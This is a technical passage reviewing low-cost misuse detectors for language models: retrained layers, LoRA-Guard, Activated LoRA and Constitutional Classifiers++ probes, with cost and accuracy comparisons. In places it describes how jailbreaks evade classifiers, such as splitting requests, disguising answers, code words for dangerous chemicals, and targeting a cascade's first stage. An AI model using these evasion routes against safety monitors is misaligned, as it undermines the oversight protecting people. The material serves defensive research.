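According to the experiment's summary, the one-layer classifier outperforms the standalone classifier that has 25 percent overhead, but the results section describes the two as performing similarly. Scores varied somewhat when the same training data was put in a different order, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. The one-layer classifier would still use only about a sixth of the computation, if the illustrative estimate of computation is roughly right.

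The one-layer classifier may also have started at a disadvantage because it has to branch off from the served model, which has already been trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers in experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku when they started from a model that had only been pretrained, perhaps because assistant training gives a model its own, broader concept of harm. The standalone classifiers in the cost comparison started from such pretrained models. However, the best full-size classifier in this experiment started from the assistant version, so the disadvantage may not apply to the largest model.

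The suffix probe scored well below the one-layer classifier, even though both used the same large model and an appended question. Training a single layer therefore worked much better than applying a linear formula. The layer has its own attention, so it can use evidence of harm from earlier in the prompt, as Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention head could. It also has far more weights, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attention or the extra weights matter more.

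Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers produced no clear improvement over retraining one. All these versions performed slightly worse than the fully retrained model, and any differences between them were within the variation between runs. An operator therefore has little reason to retrain more than one layer, at least on this task.

The appended question has roughly 120 tokens, so the relative compute it adds depends on the length of the prompt. It adds about 24 percent to the compute needed to process a 500-token prompt, but only 0.6 percent for one of 19,323 tokens, the average on Claude.ai. The illustrative 3 percent for the suffix probe corresponds to a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. For short prompts, the question would take much more compute than the retrained layer, and a small guard model could take less than either.

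The branch needs little memory. In the earlier example of a served model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, one copied layer has 350 million parameters, which take up 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The copied layer also needs its own keys and values for the prompt, which are a fortieth the size of the served model's KV cache.

### Worse validation loss but equal test performance

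The most interesting result for unfamiliar misuse is a mismatch between two measurements. Cunningham and colleagues recorded each classifier's loss on the last 100 batches of training, about 3,200 prompts. Training used each prompt only once, so these last prompts could serve as validation data from the same distribution as the training data.

The partially retrained classifiers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test prompts. A classifier with one retrained layer would have looked like a poor detector if judged only on synthetic prompts like those in the training set.

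Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger underlying model. They say a large model represents text in a way that carries over to new kinds of prompts, and a detector built on it keeps this benefit even if it fits the training data less closely. If they are right, sharing the served model's layers improves detection of unfamiliar attacks as well as saving computation.

The original Constitutional Classifiers paper provides some support. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from the same five sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet on equal amounts of data, and the larger prompt classifiers lost less performance when tested on jailbreaks with unfamiliar transformations. But Sharma and colleagues retrained all of each model's weights, so their result doesn't establish that a frozen large model with one new layer has the same advantage.

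Frozen probes also improve with the size of the model they read. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models with up to a million labelled examples. They measured the error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with enough labels, it followed

E(N) = AN^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α depend on the task, the probe and the model family. For judging whether statements are true with the Qwen2.5 family, α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model multiplied the error by 0.86. In the other four families the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. At the Qwen2.5 rate, a model four times as large would have about a quarter less error.

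Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. The probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the one on the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. However, Wu and Wei drew their training and test examples from the same datasets. Their law explains why a larger model gives a better probe on familiar data, but not why the Claude experiment produced good test performance despite poor results on familiar data.

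There is less evidence on how model size affects transfer to new data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), probes trained on spam emails tended to do better on spam text messages when they used activations from larger Qwen3 models. But a larger model doesn't guarantee good transfer. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts scored above 98 percent on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on new data, across models of all the sizes tested.

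Alternatively, retraining fewer layers may do less damage to what the model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full retraining with a linear probe on ten image-recognition tasks. On familiar images, full retraining averaged 85 percent accuracy and the probe 83 percent. On unfamiliar images, full retraining averaged 59 percent and the probe 66 percent.

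They explain this by noting that training changes a network's features mainly in directions that occur in the training data, while features for other inputs change less. The final classifier adapts to the changed features, so it fits the others badly. Retraining only one layer leaves less room for this distortion, which could explain both the detector's high validation loss and its good test performance.

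The Claude results only partly fit this account. If distortion were the main influence, performance on the test prompts should have fallen as more layers were retrained. Instead, it showed no clear trend from 1 to 16 layers, and the fully retrained model did slightly better than the one-layer version. However, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect only when the pretrained features are good and the new data differ greatly from the old, and the bioweapons test may not have differed enough. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to retrain depend on how the data change. For corrupted images, retraining only the first few layers worked best.

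Part of the mismatch could also come from comparing two different measures. Validation loss depends on how confident a classifier is, whereas log-space AUROC depends only on the order of its scores. A classifier that gives every harmful prompt a probability of 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 has a loss of 0.51, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.01, even though both rank the prompts perfectly. The partially retrained classifiers may have been less confident, in which case their high loss is weak evidence of how well they generalize. The learning rate may also have contributed, because Cunningham and colleagues chose their rule for setting it based on near-maximum test performance in early experiments, not on validation loss.

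The simplest check would be to calculate log-space AUROC on the familiar prompts as well. If the one-layer classifier matched the 25 percent classifier there too, its apparent advantage in generalization would disappear. The advantage would be real if the one-layer classifier did clearly worse on familiar prompts but equally well on unfamiliar ones.

Two further experiments could separate the explanations. Retraining only the last layer of each of the five models would show whether the loss of performance on unfamiliar prompts is smaller in larger models. Developers could also retrain all of the largest model, stopping once its validation performance matches that of the one-layer classifier. If the two did equally well on new attacks, model size would be the likely cause. If the fully retrained copy did worse, leaving the lower layers unchanged would probably matter more.

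### A cheap first stage

Cunningham and colleagues also used the cheap detectors as the first stage of a cascade. The first stage clears every prompt that scores below a threshold, and a fully retrained copy of the largest model examines the rest. The average cost is

C = C₁ + fC₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they make up a negligible share of real traffic.

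Suppose the first stage passes on 5 percent of harmless prompts and the second stage uses as much computation as the served model. With the illustrative figures, a cascade that starts with one retrained layer uses 4.25 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.25 percent of the served model's computation. One that starts with a moving-average probe uses 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 percent. Almost all of that 5.1 percent comes from the second stage, so reducing the probe's computation further would not noticeably reduce the total.

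The retrained layer is a more accurate first stage than the probe but takes more computation. To make up for this, it must catch the same attacks while passing on a share of harmless prompts that is more than 4.15 percentage points smaller. For example, if the probe had to pass on 8 percent and the retrained layer only 3 percent, total computation would be 8.1 percent with the probe and 7.25 percent with the retrained layer. If the total were limited to 5 percent, the probe could pass on 4.9 percent of harmless prompts and the retrained layer only 0.75 percent.

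In the experiment, both designs cut the compute needed for the full-size classifier by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe did best when total compute had to stay under 5 percent. Both outperformed the small standalone classifiers as a first stage.

Some cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. A cascade flags a prompt only if both stages do, so a false alarm occurs only when both stages misclassify a harmless prompt. If the stages make different mistakes, the first stage removes more false alarms than real attacks. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly reports that, in a related task, a cascade outperformed both of its parts even when the second-stage model was less accurate than the probe.

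The rule that both stages must agree also limits detection. If the first stage catches 95 percent of attacks at the chosen threshold, no second stage can raise the total above 95 percent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest letting the first stage decide clear cases in both directions and pass on only the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues built such a two-threshold cascade for Gemini. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's later production system also has two stages, and *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 percent more computation.

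### Untested attacks and other limits

The attackers had written their prompts against Claude 3.5 models with separate guard models. Cunningham and colleagues replayed those prompts to detectors built on Claude 3 Sonnet, so none of the attacks had been designed to evade these detectors. An attacker who could try variations against a retrained layer might find weaknesses that these prompts don't exploit. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a particular risk for probes, because they are part of the model under attack. The one-layer classifier also shares nearly all its layers with that model, so a prompt that confuses the shared layers could affect both the model's answer and the detector. In a cascade, an attacker only needs to get the first stage to classify a harmful prompt as harmless with high confidence.

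The results also combine familiar transformations, unfamiliar transformations and human attacks in one score. A detector could get a good score by doing very well on the familiar transformations and only moderately on the rest. Separate scores would show how well the one-layer classifier detects attacks unlike those in its training data.

The experiment covers only biological weapons, and OR-Bench contains few harmless questions close to that subject. Such questions can cause many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers flagged fewer questions at the same level of robustness, so a detector based on the full served model might also do better than a small guard model here, but Cunningham and colleagues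 didn't test this.

All the detectors scored only prompts. Using the retrained layer to score an answer after every token would require processing the appended question, about 120 extra tokens, each time. Sharma and colleagues avoided this in their answer classifier by using a linear head without a question, although they had found that design less accurate.

Finally, the small guard models might have performed better with different training. Anthropic trained each one on an amount of text proportional to its size. Developers who wanted a small model mainly for classification that uses little compute could train it on much more text or distil it from a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that either step might make small guard models the better choice.

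## Low-rank adapters on the served model: LoRA-Guard and Activated LoRA

Retraining one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet meant storing a second copy of that layer. A low-rank adapter can change every layer with far fewer new parameters, because it stores only a compact correction to each weight matrix. With the adapter on, the served model works as a full-size guard model, and the extra weights take almost no memory. Whether the guard model can also reuse computation the served model has already done depends on which tokens the adapter is applied to.

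### The low-rank update

An adapter replaces a weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, by

W + (α/r)BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant that scales the correction. The number r is the adapter's rank. A computes r weighted sums of the incoming activation vector, and B converts each sum into a change along one direction of the output. The product BA is as large as W, but it can change the output in only r directions. Either A or B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

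Each query matrix in Llama 2 7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for one such matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 0.39 percent as many. Adapting the query and key matrices in all 32 layers takes 64 adapters with about 4.2 million numbers in total, compared with the model's 6.7 billion parameters.

A developer can add BA to W permanently, which makes the adapted model exactly as fast as the original but changes its answers. Keeping BA separate adds a few operations per token but lets the serving software turn the adapter on for one request and off for the next.

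### A chat model with a guard path

In *LoRA-Guard* (EMNLP, November 2024), Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues at Samsung proposed using this switch to turn a chat model into its own guard. They had mobile phones in mind, where a separate guard model with billions of parameters would take up memory that the chat model needs.

On the generation path, the adapters are off and the model writes its answer with its original output layer, so the guard cannot make the answers worse. On the guard path, the adapters are on and a linear classification head replaces the output layer. This path can score the prompt, the answer or both together. Training updates only the head and the adapters, which act on the query and key matrices.

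Elesedy and colleagues built detectors on the chat models TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained one set on 4,096 prompt-response pairs from ToxicChat and another on 1,004 prompts from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which labels eight categories of harm. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores the share of harmful examples in the test set, so a good score on one dataset may be no better than chance on another.

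On ToxicChat, the three detectors scored 0.88 to 0.91. Llama Guard scored 0.63 without training on the dataset and 0.81 when fully fine-tuned on it. Elesedy and colleagues took the 0.81 figure from a chart in the Llama Guard paper and assume it covers prompts alone, while their own detectors also received the responses. The closest competitor, ToxicChat-T5-large, scored 0.89. It is a separate guard with 738 million parameters, also trained on ToxicChat.

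LoRA-Guard's claim of 100 to 1,000 times lower overhead refers to parameter count. The adapters in its main results have 3.4 million to 54.6 million parameters. Llama Guard has 6.7 billion, about 120 to 2,000 times as many.

### How much the adapters add to a head

Elesedy and colleagues also trained heads on the unmodified chat models, which gives a direct comparison with the designs that leave activations unchanged. The table shows AUPRC on ToxicChat, with the best batch size for each head.

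| Served model | Linear head, no adapters | MLP head, no adapters | Adapters and linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The adapters raised the better head's score by 0.10 to 0.19. On three of the four datasets in Apple's study, however, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B came within 0.01 of a full-size guard made with a low-rank adapter.

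The choice of measure probably accounts for part of this. Only about 7 percent of ToxicChat's pairs are harmful, so a false positive rate of 7 percent would produce almost as many false alarms as there are harmful pairs. On such a dataset, AUPRC depends heavily on how a detector ranks its highest-scoring examples, which barely affects AUROC. Operators care about those examples too, so the gap favours adapters. However, the heads use only the final layer, and Jiao and colleagues found that middle layers make better probes. The heads were also trained with the adapters' procedure, without a separate learning-rate search.

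In a second version of the paper, from December 2024, the gap was much smaller. Elesedy and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on about 24,700 examples from BeaverTails, using three newer Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The adapted detectors had an AUPRC of 0.94 to 0.95, and linear heads alone had 0.91 to 0.93. At the default threshold, the heads flagged 30 to 38 percent of harmless examples and the adapted models 11 to 16 percent, but the heads also caught more of the harmful ones, so part of that difference comes from where the threshold fell. More than half of the BeaverTails test examples are harmful, which makes AUPRC there less informative about performance at low false positive rates.

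On ToxicChat, the larger rank-128 adapters had a lower median score than those of rank 8 or 32 in almost every configuration. In one of these configurations, the best and worst of three training runs differed by 0.74. With only 4,096 training examples, an operator would do better to start with a small rank and train several times.

### Moving LoRA-Guard to another dataset

In the first version of the paper, Elesedy and colleagues tested each set of detectors on the other dataset. Detectors trained on ToxicChat scored 0.79 to 0.81 on the OpenAI benchmark, at most 0.04 below those trained on it. Detectors trained on the OpenAI benchmark scored only 0.19 to 0.39 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for those trained on ToxicChat. The researchers conclude that training on ToxicChat seems to generalize with marginal loss and training on the OpenAI benchmark does not. They suggest that ToxicChat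 may contain the OpenAI benchmark's kinds of harm but not the reverse, or that ToxicChat's jailbreaks and different format may be responsible.

Their own results suggest that the apparent success reflects the high share of harmful prompts in the test set. One configuration trained on the OpenAI benchmark flagged nearly every test prompt, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.76. The precision of a detector that flags everything equals the share of harmful examples, so about three-quarters of the test prompts must have counted as harmful. This is probably because Elesedy and colleagues treated every prompt with a missing label as harmful. Random guessing would therefore score about 0.76, so a detector at 0.80 is only slightly better than chance on this test. Even the detectors trained on the benchmark reached only 0.82 to 0.83. The scores of 0.19 to 0.39 on ToxicChat are lower but further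 above chance, which is about 0.07 there.

For the second version, they removed the ambiguous prompts from the OpenAI benchmark and tested the BeaverTails detectors on both datasets. The table gives AUPRC.

| Detector | OpenAI benchmark | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.36 |
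| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.32 |

Llama Guard 3 was better on the first dataset and LoRA-Guard on the second, where every detector did badly. The results in the OpenAI column call for some caution. At the default threshold, the 1-billion-parameter LoRA-Guard caught 54 percent of harmful prompts and flagged 52 percent of harmless ones, which is close to flagging at random. The precision, recall and false positive rates are also inconsistent. LoRA-Guard's rates imply that about 80 percent of the prompts were harmful, and Llama Guard's imply about 60 percent, though both were supposedly tested on the same data.

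The ToxicChat column is more informative. Adapters on Llama 3 8B scored 0.90 on ToxicChat after training on it, while adapters on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 after training on BeaverTails, which supplied six times as many examples. The gap is probably due to differences in what the two datasets contain and count as harmful. Jailbreaks were not the main cause, because removing them did not improve the scores. Judging only the prompts improved them slightly. Elesedy and colleagues list new categories of harm as a risk.

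Neither version tested the heads without adapters on a new dataset, so it is unclear whether the adapters' advantage over a head holds on other data or comes from fitting one dataset's labels more closely.

### Less memory but a second full pass

At two bytes per parameter, the adapters for Llama 3 8B on ToxicChat take up about 7 megabytes, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for Llama Guard. A phone may have enough memory for the adapters but not for a separate guard model of that size.

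The saving does not extend to computation, because LoRA-Guard, like any ordinary adapter, has to process the whole text again. It leaves the value matrices unchanged, but its changes to attention in the first layer alter the inputs to all later layers, so the values computed there change too.

With Llama 3 8B, LoRA-Guard's guard path takes about 16 billion operations per token. Llama Guard takes 13.5 billion, and ToxicChat-T5-large, which was about as accurate on ToxicChat, takes at most 1.5 billion. An operator with memory to spare would be better off with the small separate guard. A guard path on TinyLlama uses less computation than Llama Guard because TinyLlama is a smaller model. The paper mentions shorter inference time in its conclusion but reports no timings.

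The second pass might take little extra time in one case, when the operator scores the answer as it is generated. Memory traffic limits decoding speed, and serving software can process requests with and without adapters in one batch, so both passes could run together and read the shared weights once. This would still double the arithmetic and require a second KV cache, and it would not help with the prompt, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

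In later work, Krishna and colleagues used a guard of this type as their compute-heavy baseline. To save compute, researchers at IBM changed the adapter so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again.

### Switching the adapter on after the prompt

Activated LoRA applies the correction only to tokens from a chosen position onwards. If the adapter switches on at token t, the key for token i is

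Kᵢ = xᵢW for i < t, and Kᵢ = xᵢ(W + Δ) for i ≥ t,

where xᵢ is the activation vector entering the layer, W is the layer's key matrix and Δ is the low-rank correction. Queries and values follow the same rule with their own matrices.

Tokens before t go through the original weights and attend only to earlier tokens, which also went through those weights. Their activations therefore match the served model's exactly in the first layer, and so in every later layer, as Greenewald and colleagues prove by induction. The adapter can reuse the served model's KV cache for tokens before t, and the served model can reuse the cache for those tokens if the adapter runs first. If an operator checks a prompt before answering it, the software processes the prompt only once.

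The software turns on the adapter by appending a short *activation sequence* to the text. IBM's sequences are mostly three or four tokens long and resemble the markers that open a speaker's turn, with the task's name in place of the speaker's. Starting the adapter at this sequence, instead of at the first output token, gives the adapted weights a few more tokens to gather information.

Anthropic's one-layer classifier recomputes the top layer for every token of the prompt, while Activated LoRA recomputes every layer, but only for the last few tokens.

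### A worked example: 4,000 cached tokens and 50 new ones

Let C be the number of tokens already in the cache and N the number of new tokens, including the activation sequence. Ignoring constant factors, attention takes C × N operations with an activated adapter and (C + N)² with an ordinary one, which has to process everything. With 4,000 cached tokens and 50 new ones, that is

4,000 × 50 = 200,000 and 4,050² ≈ 16.4 million,

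so the activated adapter needs about 82 times fewer.

This formula overstates the saving in attention because it counts every pair of tokens for the ordinary adapter. Each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens, which reduces the second number to about 8.2 million and the ratio to 41. But attention is a small part of the computation at this length. Most operations are multiplications by weight matrices, and their number is proportional to the number of tokens processed. The ordinary adapter processes 4,050 tokens and the activated one 50, a ratio of 81. For the earlier example of a served model with 14 billion parameters, the ordinary adapter takes about 117 trillion operations in total and the activated one 1.5 trillion, a ratio of 79.

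A misuse check can need only a four-token activation sequence, because the model's prediction after the last of these tokens is the verdict. After a 4,000-token prompt, this adds about 0.1 percent to the served model's computation. One retrained layer in the same model would add 2.5 percent, and Anthropic's 120-token question would add 3 percent.

The advantage disappears if the operator wants a new score after every token of the answer. Each score requires running the activation sequence through the whole model, so a four-token sequence would take about four times as much computation as writing the answer. Checking once every 200 tokens would add about 2 percent.

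The activated adapter also uses less memory. It stores keys and values for only the 50 new tokens, whereas an ordinary adapter needs its own cache for all 4,050. Five detectors could share one cached prompt and add 250 tokens of cache in total.

### Accuracy compared with an ordinary adapter

Greenewald and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA and Activated LoRA adapters on seven general language tasks with four models, choosing the rank and learning rate separately for each combination. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and ordinary adapters scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average.

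They take this as evidence that the two are comparable, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. Two of the tasks had only 11 and 18 test questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the activated adapter scored 37 points higher on one task and 51 points lower on another. Because the results vary this much, the average difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. On the task closest to moderation, sorting hateful Bengali posts by type, the activated adapter scored 3 to 15 points higher on all four models.

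IBM's jailbreak detector is more directly relevant to misuse. Greenewald and colleagues built it on Granite 3.2 8B, one of IBM's open models, and trained it on 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts from public and private collections, focusing on prompts that use social manipulation. The detector outputs "Y" or "N". They tested it on 3,282 prompts from datasets not used in training. The harmful ones included jailbreaks collected online and prompts from ToxicChat and a cybersecurity benchmark.

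| Adapter | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated LoRA | 92.5% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.3% | 89.8% | 1.1% |

The paper describes this as very little difference. These rates imply that about half the prompts were attacks, so the activated adapter missed about a third more attacks than the ordinary one, roughly 225 compared with 167. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were tested, but it might be due to variation between training runs, since the paper reports a single result for each adapter.

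Catching 86 percent of attacks from unfamiliar sources is a good result for a check that uses so little computation, and this test is more relevant than any in LoRA-Guard. But all the harmless prompts came from one collection of ordinary instructions, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would handle harmless security questions or fiction that resemble an attack. The detector would also have to work at a false positive rate below 1.3 percent. The new datasets may not contain new attack techniques, and the paper doesn't report separate scores by type of attack. It also doesn't test a linear probe or a separate guard model on the same prompts, so we don't know how much of the 86 percent a detector that uses less computation would have caught.

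### Measured latency in vLLM

In a first experiment with a modified version of vLLM, Greenewald and colleagues tested seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote 256 tokens, and an adapter then evaluated the result in 16 tokens. After a 250-token prompt, the activated adapter finished its evaluation two to seven times faster than an ordinary one. After the longest prompts, it finished more than 20 times faster for most models.

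In December 2025, Li and colleagues described a fuller implementation. For cache blocks before the activation point, they left the adapter's identity out of vLLM's labels, so the adapter's blocks match the served model's. For tokens that still need processing, the software computes both the adapted and unadapted results and uses a mask to select the right one, which lets requests with different activation points share a batch.

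With this version, an activated adapter produced 16 tokens up to 58 times faster than an ordinary one, and its first token more than 100 times faster. The first-token speedup is more relevant to a jailbreak detector, because its verdict is a single letter. Li and colleagues found that the gains grew with the size of the model and the length of the text. Some of the gains came from requests spending less time in the queue, in addition to faster prompt processing.

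These are the largest speedups measured over an adapter that has to reread the whole text. Most of a user's wait comes from the served model's own computation, so the user does not get an answer 58 times sooner.

### The price of an unadapted prompt

An ordinary adapter can change the keys and values the model computes for each word of the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a recipe in which an innocent word stands for a dangerous chemical. If the adapter is active throughout, the model can learn to encode in that word's keys and values that the word is suspicious, and later tokens can easily retrieve this information. An activated adapter has to work with the keys and values that the served model computed to answer the user. It can only learn better queries for the last few tokens and then combine what they retrieve.

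This is why activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank. Greenewald and colleagues never needed a rank above 32, and the additional parameters barely affect speed. But a higher rank cannot restore information missing from the served model's keys and values for the prompt. If a disguise prevents the served model from representing a request as dangerous, the activated adapter has less information to use than an ordinary adapter or a separate guard. A model that cannot recognize a request may also be unable to answer it usefully, so how much this matters depends on how many attacks evade the detector and still get a useful answer.

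Leaving the prompt unadapted could in principle help detect unfamiliar attacks, because it avoids the distortion of pretrained features that Kumar and colleagues describe. IBM's jailbreak test does not support this. Its prompts came from new sources, where the benefit should have appeared, but the ordinary adapter caught more attacks. One test on one model is not conclusive, especially without scores on familiar prompts to show whether the gap between the adapters narrowed or widened on the new ones.

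## Pairing a probe with a separate classifier: Constitutional Classifiers++

Retrained layers, side networks and adapters are all meant to improve on a linear probe while using less computation than a guard model. An operator can instead combine a probe that scores all traffic with a guard model that examines only the exchanges with a high probe score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes a system of this kind built by Anthropic. To be worth deploying, an intermediate design has to compete with this combination, which is harder than beating a probe or a guard model alone.

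### Checking the prompt and the answer together

The previous generation of Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this. One spread a harmful request across harmless-looking material so that the prompt classifier missed it. The other got the served model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the answer classifier, which did not receive the prompt.

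Such disguises also make the served model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 percent of the questions in the hardest part of GPQA without an attack, but only 32.3 and 49 percent under two such attacks. The researchers were concerned by this difference between the attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's ability even less.

Anthropic therefore switched to an *exchange classifier*, a single guard model that reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in that context. It needed 50 percent more computation than the two separate classifiers because a model the size of Claude Haiku now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

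A probe gets the same context with almost no extra compute. Activations computed during the answer already reflect the prompt, so any probe that reads them is an exchange classifier.

### A loss for harm that begins partway through

The new probe joins the activations of all layers at token t into one vector ψₜ and computes a logit, zₜ = w·ψₜ + b. The estimated probability of harm is σ(zₜ), which is above one half when the logit is positive.

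The probe has to score every token so that the operator can stop a harmful answer before it is complete, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Xuan and colleagues solved the same problem in ShieldHead by correcting the token labels during training. Cunningham and colleagues kept the exchange-level labels and changed how the probe learns from them.

One change is *logit smoothing*, which replaces each logit with the average of the last 16:

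z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16.

If one token has a logit of 20 and the 15 before it each have −4, the average over all 16 is −2.5, so a single high-scoring token does not trigger the detector. The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number per conversation.

The other change is a *softmax-weighted loss*:

L = Σₜ cₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where cₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

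The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability p of harm: −ln p if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. Both sums run from the 16th token to the last. The weights cₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on those tokens.

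Suppose exchanges A and B begin with the same 100 tokens of ordinary chemistry homework. The next 20 tokens of A are harmful, while B continues with homework. If all tokens have equal weight in the loss, A's label pushes the scores for the opening up and B's label pushes them down. Because the opening is identical in both, its loss is lowest when the probe gives it a 0.5 probability of harm, so training would push the probe toward that score even though the homework is harmless.

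The table shows the loss in four cases, assuming that the smoothed logit is always either −4 (confidently harmless) or +4 (confidently harmful).

| Exchange and scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, −4 for the opening and +4 for the harmful part | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| A, −4 throughout | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| B, −4 throughout | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B, −4 for the opening and +4 for the last 20 tokens | 0.68 | 4.01 |

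With equal weights, a probe that scores A correctly has a barely lower loss than one that misses the harm, because most of the loss comes from the harmless opening. With softmax weights, the opening's 100 tokens together receive only 0.17 percent of the weight, so the probe can score them as harmless with almost no penalty. It still incurs a large loss if it scores all of A as harmless. The loss from a false alarm in B is about six times as large as with equal weights, which suits a detector that blocks the rest of an answer after a single flag.

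In tests on recorded attacks, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. Averaging over 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more. A loss from the original Constitutional Classifiers that uses the highest score so far also performed worse, possibly because the probe then learns from only one token in each training step.

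Using every layer also reduced attack success to about 1.4 percent, lower than with any smaller selection of layers. Because the probe is linear, this is direct evidence that extra layers help even without a non-linear head, which the SIREN experiments could not show.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchange dataset and found that more examples did not help. They labeled the examples with probabilities from a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, but the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

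### The test on 7,000 recorded attacks

For the main offline comparison, Cunningham and colleagues built the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two guard models, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a fine-tuned internal model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat.

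The probe, which is a linear formula, did better than the smaller guard model and almost as well as the Haiku one. It probably did this well in part because it uses the activations of a larger language model. The retrained layer in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment had the same advantage.

Using WildChat as the harmless text favours the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged more benign science requests than the guard model did, but not how many more. If they had set the thresholds to give both classifiers the same false-alarm rate on science questions, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and missed more attacks. Students and researchers in chemistry and biology would also see more false alarms than the WildChat figure suggests.

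The 1.4 percent is an attack success rate, not the probe's miss rate, so attacks that produced too little harmful detail lowered it whether or not the detector flagged them. A flag near the end of an answer also counted as a successful defence, even if the attacker had already received most of the information. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate attack success.

The comparison tests unfamiliar misuse better than a random split would, because none of the people who wrote the test attacks had contributed to the training data. But different people often use similar techniques, and the researchers did not hold out any type of attack. The test attacks also covered the same subject the detectors had been trained for. The result therefore shows that the probe transfers to new attackers, but not that it transfers to new methods or new harms.

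### Why the probe and the guard model work well together

Cunningham and colleagues next combined pairs of detectors by averaging their logits:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.

The probe and the Haiku guard model together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two guard models helped only modestly, even though the smaller one uses vastly more computation than the probe.

For each pair, Constitutional Classifiers++ chose the α that gave the lowest attack success on the test set itself, which normally makes a result look better than it would on new data. The effect is probably small here because there is only one number to tune, both pairs got the same advantage from this, and equal weights were already close to the best choice for the probe and the Haiku model. Choosing α on a separate set of attacks would still have given more trustworthy figures.

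Combining classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two scores have random errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging the scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by 5 percent when the correlation is 0.9 and by 25 percent when it is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similar the detectors were using the *Spearman rank correlation*, which compares how two detectors rank the attacks by score. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The smaller guard model's ranking agreed more with the Haiku guard model's than the probe's ranking did. The researchers conclude that the probe picks up signals that the guard models miss.

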